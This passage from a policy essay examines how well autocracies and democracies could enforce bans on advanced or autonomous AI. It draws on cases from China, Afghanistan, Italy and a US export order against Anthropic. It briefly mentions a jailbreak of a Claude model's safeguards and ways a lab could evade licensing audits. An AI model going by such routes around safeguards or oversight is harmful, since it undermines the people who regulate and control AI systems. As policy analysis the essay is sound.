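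Much of the harm lands on third countries, which are neither the source nor the rival. If a share t falls on them, the harm term shrinks from (1 − 2s)h to (1 − 2s − t)h. In the earlier example, the democracy fell behind by 6.4 when a fifth of the harm reached the autocracy. If another three tenths went to third countries, the democracy would come out ahead by 0.8, but it would have pushed half of the damage onto other countries, including its own allies.

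The other is that s need not be the same in both directions. Attackers everywhere may prefer rich targets in open societies, and police in an autocracy might ignore criminals who rob only foreigners. Suppose that a fifth of the harm from the democracy's leakage reaches the autocracy, but nine tenths of the harm from the autocracy's leakage reaches the democracy. The democracy then falls behind by 14.8, more than twice as much as before. This is probably the best defence of the leakage argument, because it does not require the democracy to be especially lawless. The British and American warnings cannot show whether s differs by direction, because they count attacks on Western organisations and contain almost nothing about attacks on Chinese ones.

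### Whether governments would care about the gap

In the example above, the democracy gained 3.2 on its rival but lost 10.4 in absolute terms. Whether that is a good result depends on how its government weighs its lead over the rival against its own strength. Scholars of international relations call this the relative-gains problem.

Joseph Grieco's *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) started the modern debate. Grieco argued that states have no world government to protect them, so each one worries that a partner who gains more from a deal will later use that gain to get power over it. A state may therefore refuse a deal that would make it much better off if its partner would gain even more. In Grieco's formula, a state's satisfaction equals its own payoff minus k times its rival's advantage, where k is how sensitive the state is to the gap.

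Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, found that the formula permits deals that Grieco's verbal rule forbids. If a state gains 25 from a deal while its partner gains 60, and k is 0.7, its satisfaction is 25 − 0.7 × 35, or 0.5. Because this is just above zero, the state should accept the deal even though its partner gains more than twice as much. Lieshout also objected that Grieco had ignored the status quo. A state has to compare a deal with what would happen without it, so it should accept an unequal alliance if the alternative is being conquered.

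Lieshout's point about the status quo matters for the model, where the status quo is even enforcement of the same ban. If the democracy matched the autocracy's 2 units of leakage, with two fifths of the harm crossing the border, each country would lose 4 points of strength. If the democracy let its leakage rise to 10, it would lose another 6.4 points but end up 3.2 ahead. By Grieco's formula, it would prefer lax enforcement only if k were above 2, meaning it valued a point of lead more than two points of its own strength. A government that cared that much about its relative position might rationally let its citizens run harmful AI, but most governments would probably rather enforce the ban.

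The size of k depends on circumstances. *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell, 1991) presents a game-theoretic model in which states' concern for relative gains comes from the constraints they face rather than from a fixed preference. On that view, a small technological lead matters a great deal if a rival could use it to win a war, and much less if war would be ruinous for both sides. AI could raise k by making a successful first strike easier, while nuclear weapons may keep it low.

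Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that relative gains obstruct cooperation between two states but have much less effect once there are more competitors. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument, and Snidal answered with another proof that did not need them. Advanced AI is close to the two-state case. A government in Brussels or Tokyo would have less reason than the two leading states to worry about relative gains, and more reason to worry about the harm from illegal AI use.

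### Adding innovation and state programmes

The model so far contains only private leakage. Two more terms cover the main objections to the leakage argument. Strict enforcement may cost each country some legal innovation, which can be written as c_A for the autocracy and c_D for the democracy. Each government may also gain P_A or P_D from a secret programme of its own. The democracy's total change in relative power is then:

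(L_D − L_A) × (b − (1 − 2s)h) + (c_A − c_D) + (P_D − P_A)

In this example, two fifths of the harm still crosses the border, so leakage favours the democracy by 3.2. Strictness sets the autocracy back by 2 and doesn't affect the democracy. Only the autocracy cheats, and it gains 10 by doing so. The total is 3.2 + 2 − 10 = −4.8, a net shift toward the autocracy.

The autocracy comes out ahead because of its secret programme, not because of uneven domestic enforcement. Without the programme, the democracy would lead by 5.2. A crackdown that cut the democracy's leakage to 2 would make things worse, removing its gain of 3.2 and leaving it 8 behind. An observer who saw only the final result might still blame lax policing in the democracy and call for one. A crackdown would help if only a fifth of the harm crossed the border, because the democracy would then start 14.4 behind and end up 8 behind.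 The best response to a rival's cheating therefore depends on how much of the harm crosses the border, the same unknown share that the leakage argument depends on.

### Where the model breaks down

The model assumes that the benefits of illegal AI use stay in the country where it happens. In practice, a rival can copy a method or buy the finished product, which would shrink the democracy's gain from useful leakage, just as cross-border harm shrinks its loss.

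It also treats every unit of leakage alike, but enforcement would deter some users more than others. An established company has assets and a reputation to protect, so it would probably stop at the first serious threat of prosecution, while a criminal gang is already breaking the law and would probably continue. Moderate enforcement could therefore remove most of the benefit and leave much of the harm. If so, the leakage that survived in a strict autocracy would be small but unusually harmful, while a lax democracy would have a larger and more productive mix. That would weaken the leakage argument, although nobody has measured the mix in either kind of country.

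Adding units together makes even less sense when one breach, such as a model that escapes human control, can outweigh thousands of minor ones.

The formula gives absurd results when the harm is extreme. If each unit causes 1,000 in harm, split evenly between the two countries, the democracy loses 5,990 and the autocracy loses 5,998. Under the formula, the democracy comes out ahead by 8, but that lead means nothing if neither country survives.

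## How well autocracies police private use of technology

The leakage argument assumes that an autocracy can stop its own people from using a forbidden technology. Autocracies have banned many technologies and products, and outsiders have measured the effects of several of these bans, which range from near-total success to no visible change. The closest case to a ban on autonomous AI is China's 2026 response to an agent called OpenClaw. Central regulators restricted it while local governments offered companies money to build on it.

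### OpenClaw in China

OpenClaw is free software that turns a language model into an autonomous agent. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025. It runs on the user's machine, breaks a goal into smaller tasks and carries them out using the user's email, calendar and other apps. By March 2026 it was a craze in China. Gordon (2026) reports in *‘Raise a lobster’* that nearly 1,000 people queued outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen one Friday to have engineers install it on their laptops.

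News broke on 11 March that Chinese government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, had received notices warning them against installing OpenClaw on office devices (The Star, *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies*, 2026). Some employees could not install it even on personal phones that used the company's network, and one person said the ban extended to the families of military personnel. Other notices let staff install it if they got approval first. A source at one agency told Reuters that the agency had only advised staff against installing it.

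Local governments, by contrast, were already supporting OpenClaw. Cheng (2026), in *China's OpenClaw push*, reports that Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, published a ten-point support plan on 7 March and that five more districts released draft packages within a week. The Decoder's *China pushes OpenClaw "one-person companies" with millions in AI agent subsidies* reports such measures from at least seven local governments.

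| Local government | Maximum support on offer |
|---|---|
| Longgang, Shenzhen | 10 million yuan ($1.4 million) in equity investment; 2 million yuan a year towards buying or building agents |
| Hefei High-Tech Zone | 10 million yuan, including computing vouchers and equity |
| Wuxi High-Tech Zone | 5 million yuan ($730,000), mainly for industrial uses |
| Changshu | About $830,000 |
| Changzhou | About $700,000, plus $280,000 for computing |
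| Nanjing | Free office space and computing |

These were ceilings in new or draft plans, and companies may have received much less. The central state helped too. A state-backed computing platform gave each OpenClaw user 10 million free tokens, the units of text a model processes, according to China Policy's *China’s OpenClaw boom*.

The restrictions therefore applied almost entirely to the state's own staff, apart from bans in several schools. A shopkeeper in Longgang could legally use OpenClaw and get free help from the district government to set it up. Beijing was worried about data leaking from its offices. It did not try to stop private use, so whether it could have is unknown.

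In mid-March, China had 85,000 active copies of OpenClaw and the United States had 48,900, according to figures quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s platform economy is an AI deployment engine*. Americans still had more than twice as many copies per person. By September the United States also had more copies in total, Capelouto (2026) reports in *OpenClaw agent hype dies down in China*. Chinese users had lost interest largely because the software was hard to set up and the tokens were expensive.

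### The national guidelines on agents

On 8 May, three central agencies issued China's first national guidelines on AI agents. The agencies want more agents in nineteen areas, from factories to courts, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*. Developers are supposed to distinguish between decisions only the user may make, those that need the user's authorisation and those the agent may make alone. Agents in sensitive sectors may face registration, testing and recalls. For office work and entertainment, the agencies rely mainly on companies to assess themselves.

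The guidelines support a target that the State Council, China's cabinet, set in August 2025. Under that target, the "penetration rate" of AI agents and new smart devices should exceed 70 percent by 2027, as translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The plan does not specify how to measure this rate, as Australia's United States Studies Centre points out. Because the target also covers devices, China might reach it with relatively few agents. But the policy clearly favours wider use of agents. To enforce a ban on autonomous use, Beijing would have to make local officials suppress a technology that it has spent more than a year telling them to promote.

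### Why local officials protect companies

China's central government makes the rules but relies on local officials to enforce most of them. Those officials advance by delivering growth and investment, so enforcing a rule that hurts a large local employer can also hurt their careers. They can delay inspections, help the company prepare for them or send flattering figures to Beijing. When the problem becomes too serious or embarrassing to ignore, the central government sends its own inspectors and punishes officials who tolerated it. Compliance improves quickly, but once Beijing turns to other issues, growth becomes the priority again and enforcement loosens. This pattern of short, intense crackdowns is called campaign-style enforcement.

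During China's campaign against air pollution between 2013 and 2017, local governments in the smoggy provinces of Hebei and Shandong protected their industries by under-reporting emissions, disabling air-quality monitors and delaying enforcement. They changed course only when Beijing sent inspection teams that bypassed them.

AI agents already give local officials similar incentives. Cheng thinks that China's high-tech zones, which used to compete for firms and jobs, are starting to compete over how many agents they host and how much computing they use. KrASIA's *OpenClaw becomes latest AI craze for China’s local governments* quotes an official in an eastern province who admitted that the province had little basis for an AI industry, but said officials had to keep talking about AI, "otherwise you may appear to lag behind". China's leaders know that this kind of competition can become excessive.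 In March they were discussing how to rein in local subsidies that had fuelled industrial overcapacity, according to MERICS's *China’s energy security + Postponed Trump-Xi meeting + Negative list for local subsidies*.

These incentives would cause problems for ControlAI's *A Narrow Path*, which assumes that national regulators are independent of politicians. Chinese regulators answer to the Communist Party and face pressure from ministries, local governments and favoured companies. If a lab became a source of provincial pride, local officials might help write its safety assessments and postpone its inspections. The lab could also train several models just below the licensing threshold, partly on grey-market chips, and combine them after passing an audit.

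Regulators may not need full independence to enforce rules well, though. China's civil nuclear regulators also work under the Party, but they are technically competent, and the International Atomic Energy Agency carries out inspections alongside them. By most accounts this system works well. However, nuclear reactors are much easier to track than companies using AI agents.

Local officials can enforce a policy very strictly when Beijing judges them on it. For nearly three years they enforced rigid lockdowns under the zero-covid policy, until protests spread across the country in November 2022 and Beijing lifted most of the controls on 7 December. If Beijing judged officials on illegal AI use, they might enforce a ban harshly for several years. But Beijing would have to give up some of the growth it now asks them to deliver.

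### Three Chinese bans and their results

Bitcoin miners run specialised computers that compete to solve numerical puzzles and earn new coins. China had about half of the world's mining capacity before it banned the industry in 2021, according to The Block's *New data confirm that many Bitcoin miners kept operating in China*. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) lists each country's share using location data from mining pools, in which miners combine their computing power. China's reported share was zero in July and August 2021, 22.29 percent in September and 21.11 percent the following January.

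Miners could hardly have found or built that many hidden sites in a month. The Cambridge researchers think many of them never stopped, and used foreign proxy servers to disguise their location until they felt safe enough to switch to domestic ones. If so, the ban was far less effective than the reported collapse suggested. Even so, China's share of mining had more than halved, and many miners had moved abroad.

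Later estimates use different methods and are only roughly comparable. The analytics firm CryptoQuant put China's share of bitcoin mining at 15 to 20 percent in late 2025, according to Channels TV's *Bitcoin Mining In China Rebounds* (2025). Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) gives 14.1 percent for the same period, and Philpot's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2026) gives 12.2 percent by the third quarter of 2026. Philpot attributes some of the recent decline to enforcement in Xinjiang. Low bitcoin prices were also shutting down machines worldwide, but China's capacity fell 8 percent over the year while America's rose 7 percent, so enforcement probably played a part.

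Five years after China banned Bitcoin mining, miners there were still making about 115 quintillion guesses a second. A fairly modern machine makes 200 trillion guesses a second and draws about 3.5 kilowatts, so that rate would take roughly 575,000 machines and two gigawatts of electricity, enough to run more than a million H100s. A private cluster of 32 H100s, which would be illegal under Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, would draw about as much power as a dozen mining machines.

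The comparison with cryptocurrency mining probably overstates how easily someone could hide AI training. Miners can scatter their machines across sheds with poor internet connections, whereas chips that train a large model together need fast links between them. AI chips are also scarcer than mining machines. But China's mining ban suggests that its police would struggle to find every small cluster from electricity use alone.

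Totals like these can also include state-owned machines. Venezuela reaffirmed a complete mining ban in May 2026, yet its estimated mining capacity rose by 20 percent in one quarter. Philpot cites an analyst who thinks the government runs most of the country's mining and that private miners were probably not behind the increase.

In 2019, China limited under-18s to 90 minutes of online games a day, or three hours on public holidays. To test the effect, Zendle and colleagues analysed more than seven billion hours of play from tens of thousands of games (*No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry*, 2023). Heavy gaming did not become less common after the rule took effect, and an account was 1.14 times as likely as before to play heavily in any given week.

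The data did not distinguish children from adults, so an increase in adults' play could have hidden a fall in children's. They also predate a stricter rule from 2021, which allowed minors to play only on Fridays, weekends and holidays, for one hour a day. After that change, Tencent reported that minors accounted for 0.7 percent of the time spent on its games in China in September 2021, down from 6.4 percent a year earlier. But a child who plays on a parent's account counts as an adult, so the big companies may have obeyed the rule while many children got around it.

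**CFC-11**, a gas once common in foam insulation, destroys the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol, a treaty, required countries to stop producing it by 2010. But Montzka and colleagues found that emissions had risen by about 25 percent since 2012, probably because of new production (*An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, 2018). Rigby and colleagues used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 percent of the increase to eastern China (*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, 2019). Most of that came from around Shandong and Hebei, the same provinces where local governments had hidden air pollution from Beijing.

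China cracked down after foreign scientists and campaigners published their evidence. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (Park et al., 2021) reports that the region's annual CFC-11 emissions had fallen to 5,000 tonnes by 2019, about 10,000 tonnes less than in 2014–2017 and below the level before the illegal production began. Beijing could evidently enforce the ban once it tried seriously, but producers had already been breaking it for several years, and instruments outside China had exposed them. Foreign monitoring stations could not detect a banned AI agent running on an office computer in the same way, because it emits nothing they could measure.

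### The Taliban's opium ban

The Taliban banned opium poppy in Afghanistan in April 2022. Farmers grew 233,000 hectares that year and 10,800 in 2023, a fall of 95 percent, according to the UN Office on Drugs and Crime's *Afghanistan Opium Survey 2023*. Their opium income fell from $1.36 billion to $110 million. Later UN surveys found 12,800 hectares in 2024 and 10,200 in 2025, so the ban held for at least three harvests.

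An earlier Taliban ban, in 2000, reduced poppy cultivation from about 82,000 hectares to 8,000 the following year. The Taliban lost power in late 2001, before it was clear whether they could sustain the ban, and farmers were soon growing poppies on a large scale again.

The Taliban's recent poppy ban succeeded against a very large number of poor farmers, even though the Taliban have far less money and technology than China's government. One reason is that poppies are hard to hide. They grow in open fields for months, satellites can map them, and officials can destroy the crop before the farmer earns anything. The Taliban also kept enforcing the ban from one planting season to the next, despite the loss of income and violent protests in the north-east in 2024.

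The ban has worked less well against drugs that people can make indoors. The UN has warned that traffickers may be turning to synthetic drugs such as methamphetamine, which do not depend on a harvest and are easier to conceal. A person running an illegal agent at home, like a methamphetamine producer, is easier to conceal than a poppy farmer.

### What AI-assisted policing can find

An autocracy might try to overcome these limits by using AI to find offenders. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that better technology cannot fully solve this problem, because searching for very rare behaviour produces too many false alarms. In their example, a system scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. If it is 99 percent accurate, it catches most of the ten but also flags about 10,000 innocent people. The police must then investigate roughly a thousand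 innocent people for every real threat.

Illegal AI use might be common enough to change this calculation. If one person in ten ran a banned agent, the same system would flag about 108,000 of the million people, and about 92 percent of those flags would be correct. The police would have far more good leads than they could pursue. False alarms would be a bigger obstacle to finding the few people doing something especially dangerous, such as secretly modifying a powerful model.

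People also adapt to surveillance, and officials misuse it. During the 2022 banking crisis in Henan province, local officials reportedly turned depositors' covid health codes red to stop them from travelling to protest. Iran installed cameras to identify women who broke its dress code, but many women kept breaking it. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that local officials may suppress or exaggerate the figures from surveillance systems, depending on what their superiors want to hear.

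Even imperfect surveillance can reduce leakage if people fear it. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that many citizens obey because someone might be watching, though they think this weakens when people see the system fail. They also accept that AI is good at confirming the identity of known suspects and filtering material with predictable features.

Cloud companies might be able to detect agents that run on their models by looking for customers with unusually heavy use, since agents can use five to thirty times as many tokens per task as a chatbot, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. They would have to distinguish agents from lawful bulk jobs, such as translating thousands of documents. They couldn't detect agents that run on an open-weight model on someone's own hardware.

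### When an autocracy's ban is likely to work

Bans are easiest to enforce when they apply to a few large companies. In April 2026, China issued rules for AI services that imitate people and build emotional relationships with users. The rules were to take effect on 15 July, and ByteDance and Alibaba announced that they would remove custom agents from their apps Doubao and Qwen by that date (Stanciuc 2026, *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns*). Tencent had removed a similar feature in June, despite users' protests about losing their chat histories. The rules exempted workplace assistants, so these companies could comply without giving up their business customers.

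| Ban | Who had to obey | How visible the activity was | Attention from the top | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companions, China | A few large companies | High | High before the deadline | Early compliance |
| Opium, Afghanistan | Very many farmers | High | Sustained | 95 percent fall, still holding in 2025 |
| CFC-11, China | Scattered factories | Low locally, detectable from abroad | Low, then high | Years of evasion, then a rapid fall |
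| Bitcoin mining, China | Scattered miners | Moderate, easy to disguise | High in 2021, then uneven | Large fall, but considerable mining continued |
| Gaming limits, China | Children and game companies | Low at home | High, mostly directed at companies | No measured fall in heavy play |

These cases differ too much to support a general rule, but how visible an activity is seems to matter more than how many people do it. The Taliban controlled a huge number of farmers because they could see the fields. Chinese officials had far fewer CFC-11 factories to watch, yet missed or ignored them for years. Sustained attention matters most when local officials have a reason to protect offenders, because a short campaign gives those officials little reason to change permanently.

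A training cap would be among the easier bans for China to enforce, because the country has few frontier developers and the government would probably watch them closely. The main danger would be the government itself protecting a company that exceeded the cap.

A ban on autonomous use would be much harder to enforce. Beijing could order Alibaba, Tencent and other cloud providers to stop supporting agents, and they would probably comply quickly. This would stop many ordinary users, as the cost and difficulty of running OpenClaw did without any ban. But businesses with their own hardware could keep running agents, and local officials might leave them alone if the agents kept factories profitable. China would then have less illegal use than a country that barely enforced the ban, but still a substantial amount.

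In the two-country model's first example, raising the autocracy's leakage from 2 units to 8 would reduce the democracy's deficit from 6.4 to 1.6.

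## How far enforcement in democracies would leak

The size of the enforcement gap also depends on how well democracies would police their own companies and citizens. There is now a real case involving a large AI company. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, to cut foreigners off from its two newest models, and within hours nobody could use them.

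### The order against Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both ran on the same underlying model, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable had safeguards meant to stop the public from using it for hacking, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners working on cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a jailbreak, or a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the government, according to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026).

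| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | The Commerce Department's order arrives; Anthropic disables both models within hours |
| 16 June | Bloomberg publishes the order, which Commerce had kept secret |
| 23 June | A customer sues the government |
| 26 June | Commerce lets more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos |
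| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable returns worldwide |

The order barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone, as it explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026). Its older models stayed available.

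Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. These letters take effect immediately, without public consultation. Commerce had used them to block sales of advanced chips to China, but it had never used export law to control access to an AI model, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). The legal theory was that giving controlled technology to a foreigner, even in the United States, counts as exporting it to that person's home country.

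Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the theory strained. One of the rules Commerce cited concerns military-intelligence users in a few countries, such as Russia and China, but the order covered all foreigners. People who use Fable also receive its answers, not the model itself, and Commerce has long treated cloud computing as a service that its export rules do not cover. Commerce could reply that foreign laboratories can train their own models on enough of Fable's answers, but under its rules, merely potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it.

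The two sides also disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique produced only routine defensive work. In its own tests, many weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. Some observers suspected retaliation, because the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year after the company refused to let it use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. But Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that the administration also pressured a rival, OpenAI, which limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's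 request.

Anthropic got its models back after training a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models, so the 18-day order gave officials some lasting influence.

### What the case says about frontier developers

A democracy can evidently stop a large AI company very quickly. The Commerce Department needed no inspectors, police or prior court approval. It succeeded partly because Anthropic kept the models on servers it controlled, and partly because Anthropic was preparing to go public and could hardly defy a federal order. This weakens Brookings' 2023 argument that no American agency had clear authority to order a halt, though Commerce's authority could still be challenged.

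The case is a much weaker test of a ban on training. The order covered access to two finished products, and Anthropic could have obeyed it while training their successor. It would have hindered training mainly through its bar on foreign staff. Albergotti (2026), in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, points out that the leading laboratories employ so many foreigners that applying the same rule to every laboratory might have made frontier development illegal in practice.

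Anthropic also complied openly, while protesting that the order was a misunderstanding, so the episode did not show how well the government would have handled a company that only pretended to comply. Officials heard about the jailbreak because Amazon could test a product that was on sale, but outsiders cannot test a secret training run that way. The order also ended too soon to show whether a government would keep enforcing it under pressure. Rozenshtein thought the administration wanted a quick settlement because a prolonged ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. A government enforcing a ban for decades would face that pressure every year.

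Still, a few companies own most of the chips that a very large training run would need. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. All five are American, so their share of American-owned compute must be even higher. Epoch AI's data do not cover every owner, but the missing owners would need to hold a very large number of chips to change this conclusion.

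This concentration gives regulators a second point of control, because developers that rent computing power depend on cloud providers, which have their own reasons to obey the law. If Anthropic had ignored the June order, officials could have gone to Amazon. A developer that wanted to exceed a training cap would need its cloud provider to cooperate or fail to notice, and a training run that uses thousands of chips for months is hard to overlook.

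### What happened when Italy blocked ChatGPT

Businesses and individuals are harder to control because there are so many of them. The best evidence comes from Italy, whose data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks from 1 April 2023 over its use of personal data. ChatGPT was tool AI at the time, which the current proposals would leave legal, but the block shows how people in a democracy respond when a useful AI product suddenly disappears.

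The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied how the block affected programmers who share their work on GitHub. They compared the change in Italians' activity with the change in nearby countries, which should remove the influence of anything that affected them all. The first version of their paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), covered about 8,000 people. Among Italians who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing software on a given day fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. Broader measures of output showed no significant change.

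That result did not hold in a larger study. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) replaced it in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, which analyzed more than 36,000 programmers over the four working days before the block and the four after. Overall output did not change significantly, although Italians resolved fewer reported problems. Less experienced programmers became about 10 percent more likely to produce something in the first two days of the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's faulty answers may have been slowing them down.

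In a longer study, *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) found a clearer loss. They followed 88,022 programmers in Italy, France and Portugal for eight weeks before the block, throughout it, and for four weeks afterwards. Italians' productivity fell by 6.4 percent. They argue that a few days are too short to judge software development, which runs through repeated cycles of design, coding and testing. If nearly everyone had got around the block, average output should hardly have fallen, so a fair number of people must have gone without ChatGPT even though evading the block was easy.

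Others looked for ways around the block. On the first working day, Google searches in Italy for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on a 100-point relative scale. The average rise over the week was 21 points. Use of Tor bridges, hard-to-block entrances to a network that hides where its users are, rose by about 9 percent. Kreitmeir and Raschky had no daily figures on VPN use, so nobody can calculate from these numbers what share of Italians evaded the block. They add that many employers forbid VPNs and Tor on work devices, which suggests that most evasion took place at home.

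Italy's experience probably overstates how much use would leak through VPNs. A VPN worked because ChatGPT was still legal in France. Under an international ban, a VPN would help only if it connected users to a country outside the agreement or to a provider breaking the law. The Italian authority was also investigating OpenAI, not its users, so people who got around the block faced little risk of punishment.

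Other differences suggest that people would evade a ban on autonomous AI more than they evaded Italy's ban. Italians could still use rival products such as Claude, Bard and GitHub Copilot, so they had less reason to cheat, whereas a ban on autonomous use would remove every legal agent. People have also had years since 2023 to build AI into their work, so a company that has reorganised its accounts department around agents would lose far more than an Italian programmer did in April 2023.

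### Why open-weight models are the hardest case

Anthropic could switch off Fable because users never had a copy, but the publisher of an open-weight model cannot recall the copies that people have downloaded. Once the file is on a private computer, the owner can run the model offline, and the government has no provider it can tell to cut off access. Reddie notes that the export rules for model weights exempted published models because nobody could contain them after release. The Trump administration has since dropped those rules.

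The limit on private chips in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would not prevent this. It would let anyone keep up to sixteen H100s without monitoring. Together these have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to run a published model with a trillion parameters, which takes up about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. Smaller models run on an ordinary gaming computer.

Publishing a model's weights also spreads banned AI across borders. If a laboratory in Paris releases its weights, people in Texas and Shenzhen can download the same file, however strictly their own governments police local developers. China's internet controls might slow the download, but the file fits on a portable drive. Each country's supply of banned AI therefore depends on enforcement in the laxest country where anyone publishes it. This narrows the enforcement gap in one respect, because a democracy that fails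 to prevent publication supplies autocracies too. Countries would still differ in how many people dare to run the file. A rival government can also use a published model in its own programme.

Governments can do more about future releases. Few companies can afford to train a frontier model, and each would have to choose to publish one. A ban could make publishing a model as risky as selling one illegally. Governments would then face a fixed stock of old models instead of a growing one, though people could still improve the software around them.

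Nobody has measured leakage under a ban like this, and the evidence supports only rough estimates for a democracy such as the United States. This section compares those estimates with the likely gap with China.

| Group | Leakage under a training cap | Leakage under a ban on autonomous use | Likely gap with China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | Very low | Very low | Almost none, unless officials protect a favoured company |
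| Established businesses | Very low | Low to moderate | Small; China could leak more where local officials shield employers |
| Small firms and individuals | Low now, higher as training gets cheaper | High | Moderate |

The gap is widest among small users, who include most criminals. It therefore supports the leakage argument more than the same amount of illegal use by established businesses would.

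### Legal limits on enforcement

A permanent ban would have a stronger legal basis than the June order if Congress passed a law to support it, but the constitution would still restrict how the authorities could look for violations. American police generally need a warrant to search a home, and to get one they must give a judge good reason to suspect that particular place. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court applied this rule to federal agents who had pointed a thermal camera at a house to detect lamps for growing cannabis. A rack of AI chips in a garage also gives off a lot of heat, but the police could not scan a neighbourhood for it without warrants. Data centres have less protection, because courts give regulators more freedom to inspect businesses in closely regulated industries.

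Publishers of open-weight models could argue that a ban on releasing them violates free speech. Export law already exempts widely available software, an exception that Harvard Law Review traces to First Amendment values. Such disputes can last years. Defense Distributed, a company that publishes plans for 3D-printed guns, sued in 2018 over export limits on the files, and the case was still before a judge in 2023 (*Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al*, U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, 2023). By then, the federal agency it was suing no longer regulated the files under arms-export rules. Courts have not settled whether the billions of numbers produced by a training run count as speech, as a programmer's code can.

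In the United States, federalism would hinder enforcement mostly against small users of banned AI, since federal officials could supervise a few dozen large data centres themselves. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not make local sheriffs carry out background checks for a federal gun law. The federal government would therefore need willing states to help it pursue small users, and some might refuse. Many states have licensed cannabis shops despite a federal ban on the drug. A state that wanted to attract technology companies could similarly tolerate AI agents, much as Chinese localities have protected polluting factories.

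Companies and their customers would also sue. Eleven days after the June order, the software company Legion LegalTech asked a federal court to strike it down, The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion was only a customer of Anthropic, so a government could face lawsuits even when the developer chose to cooperate. Such cases can take months. About six months after the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, the company's separate suit over the blacklisting ended in a ruling that the government had violated the company's constitutional rights, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). The court called the government's evidence "slim" in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

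Not all of these limits produce leakage. If a judge suspends part of a ban, a company can legally carry on, so the ban is narrower but no one is breaking it. A rival government that sees American companies doing what its own companies had to stop doing might still conclude that the United States had broken the agreement.

### Who would report violations

The same openness makes organised violations harder to hide. The Commerce Department meant to keep its order to Anthropic secret, but Bloomberg published it four days later. Reporters could similarly expose an illegal training run. Competitors have a motive to report one another, and lawsuits can force companies to hand over internal documents. By contrast, foreign scientists had to expose the illegal production of CFC-11 in China.

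Employees may be the most useful source, because a large project needs many of them. Suppose 200 people know about an illegal training run, and each has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. If only three people know, the chance is about 3 percent. The true figures would differ, because real employees influence one another and a company could keep most of them from knowing that a run was illegal. But large projects would still be much more likely to be reported than small ones.

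A government could raise those odds by paying for information. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects in large fraud cases. A similar reward for reporting illegal training could make an engineer rich. Autocracies can pay informers too, but people there have less reason to trust officials to protect them if the culprit has powerful friends, and even less if the culprit is the state.

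None of this would catch someone who runs an old model alone at home. Journalists would have little interest in the story, and there might be no colleague to report it.

### Whether closing the gap would require mass surveillance

To find those people, a government could require every new computer to carry software that reports banned models, or it could search internet traffic for signs of AI agents. Either method would expose the activities of millions of people who had done nothing wrong, and a later government could use the same system against its opponents. A democracy that closed the gap this way might keep its relative power but lose much of the privacy and political freedom that made it worth protecting.

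It would also meet resistance from the people best able to build such a system. When Anthropic sued over its blacklisting by the Pentagon, dozens of scientists from OpenAI and Google supported the company in a letter to the court. They wrote that existing AI "should not be available for domestic mass surveillance of the American people", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label*.

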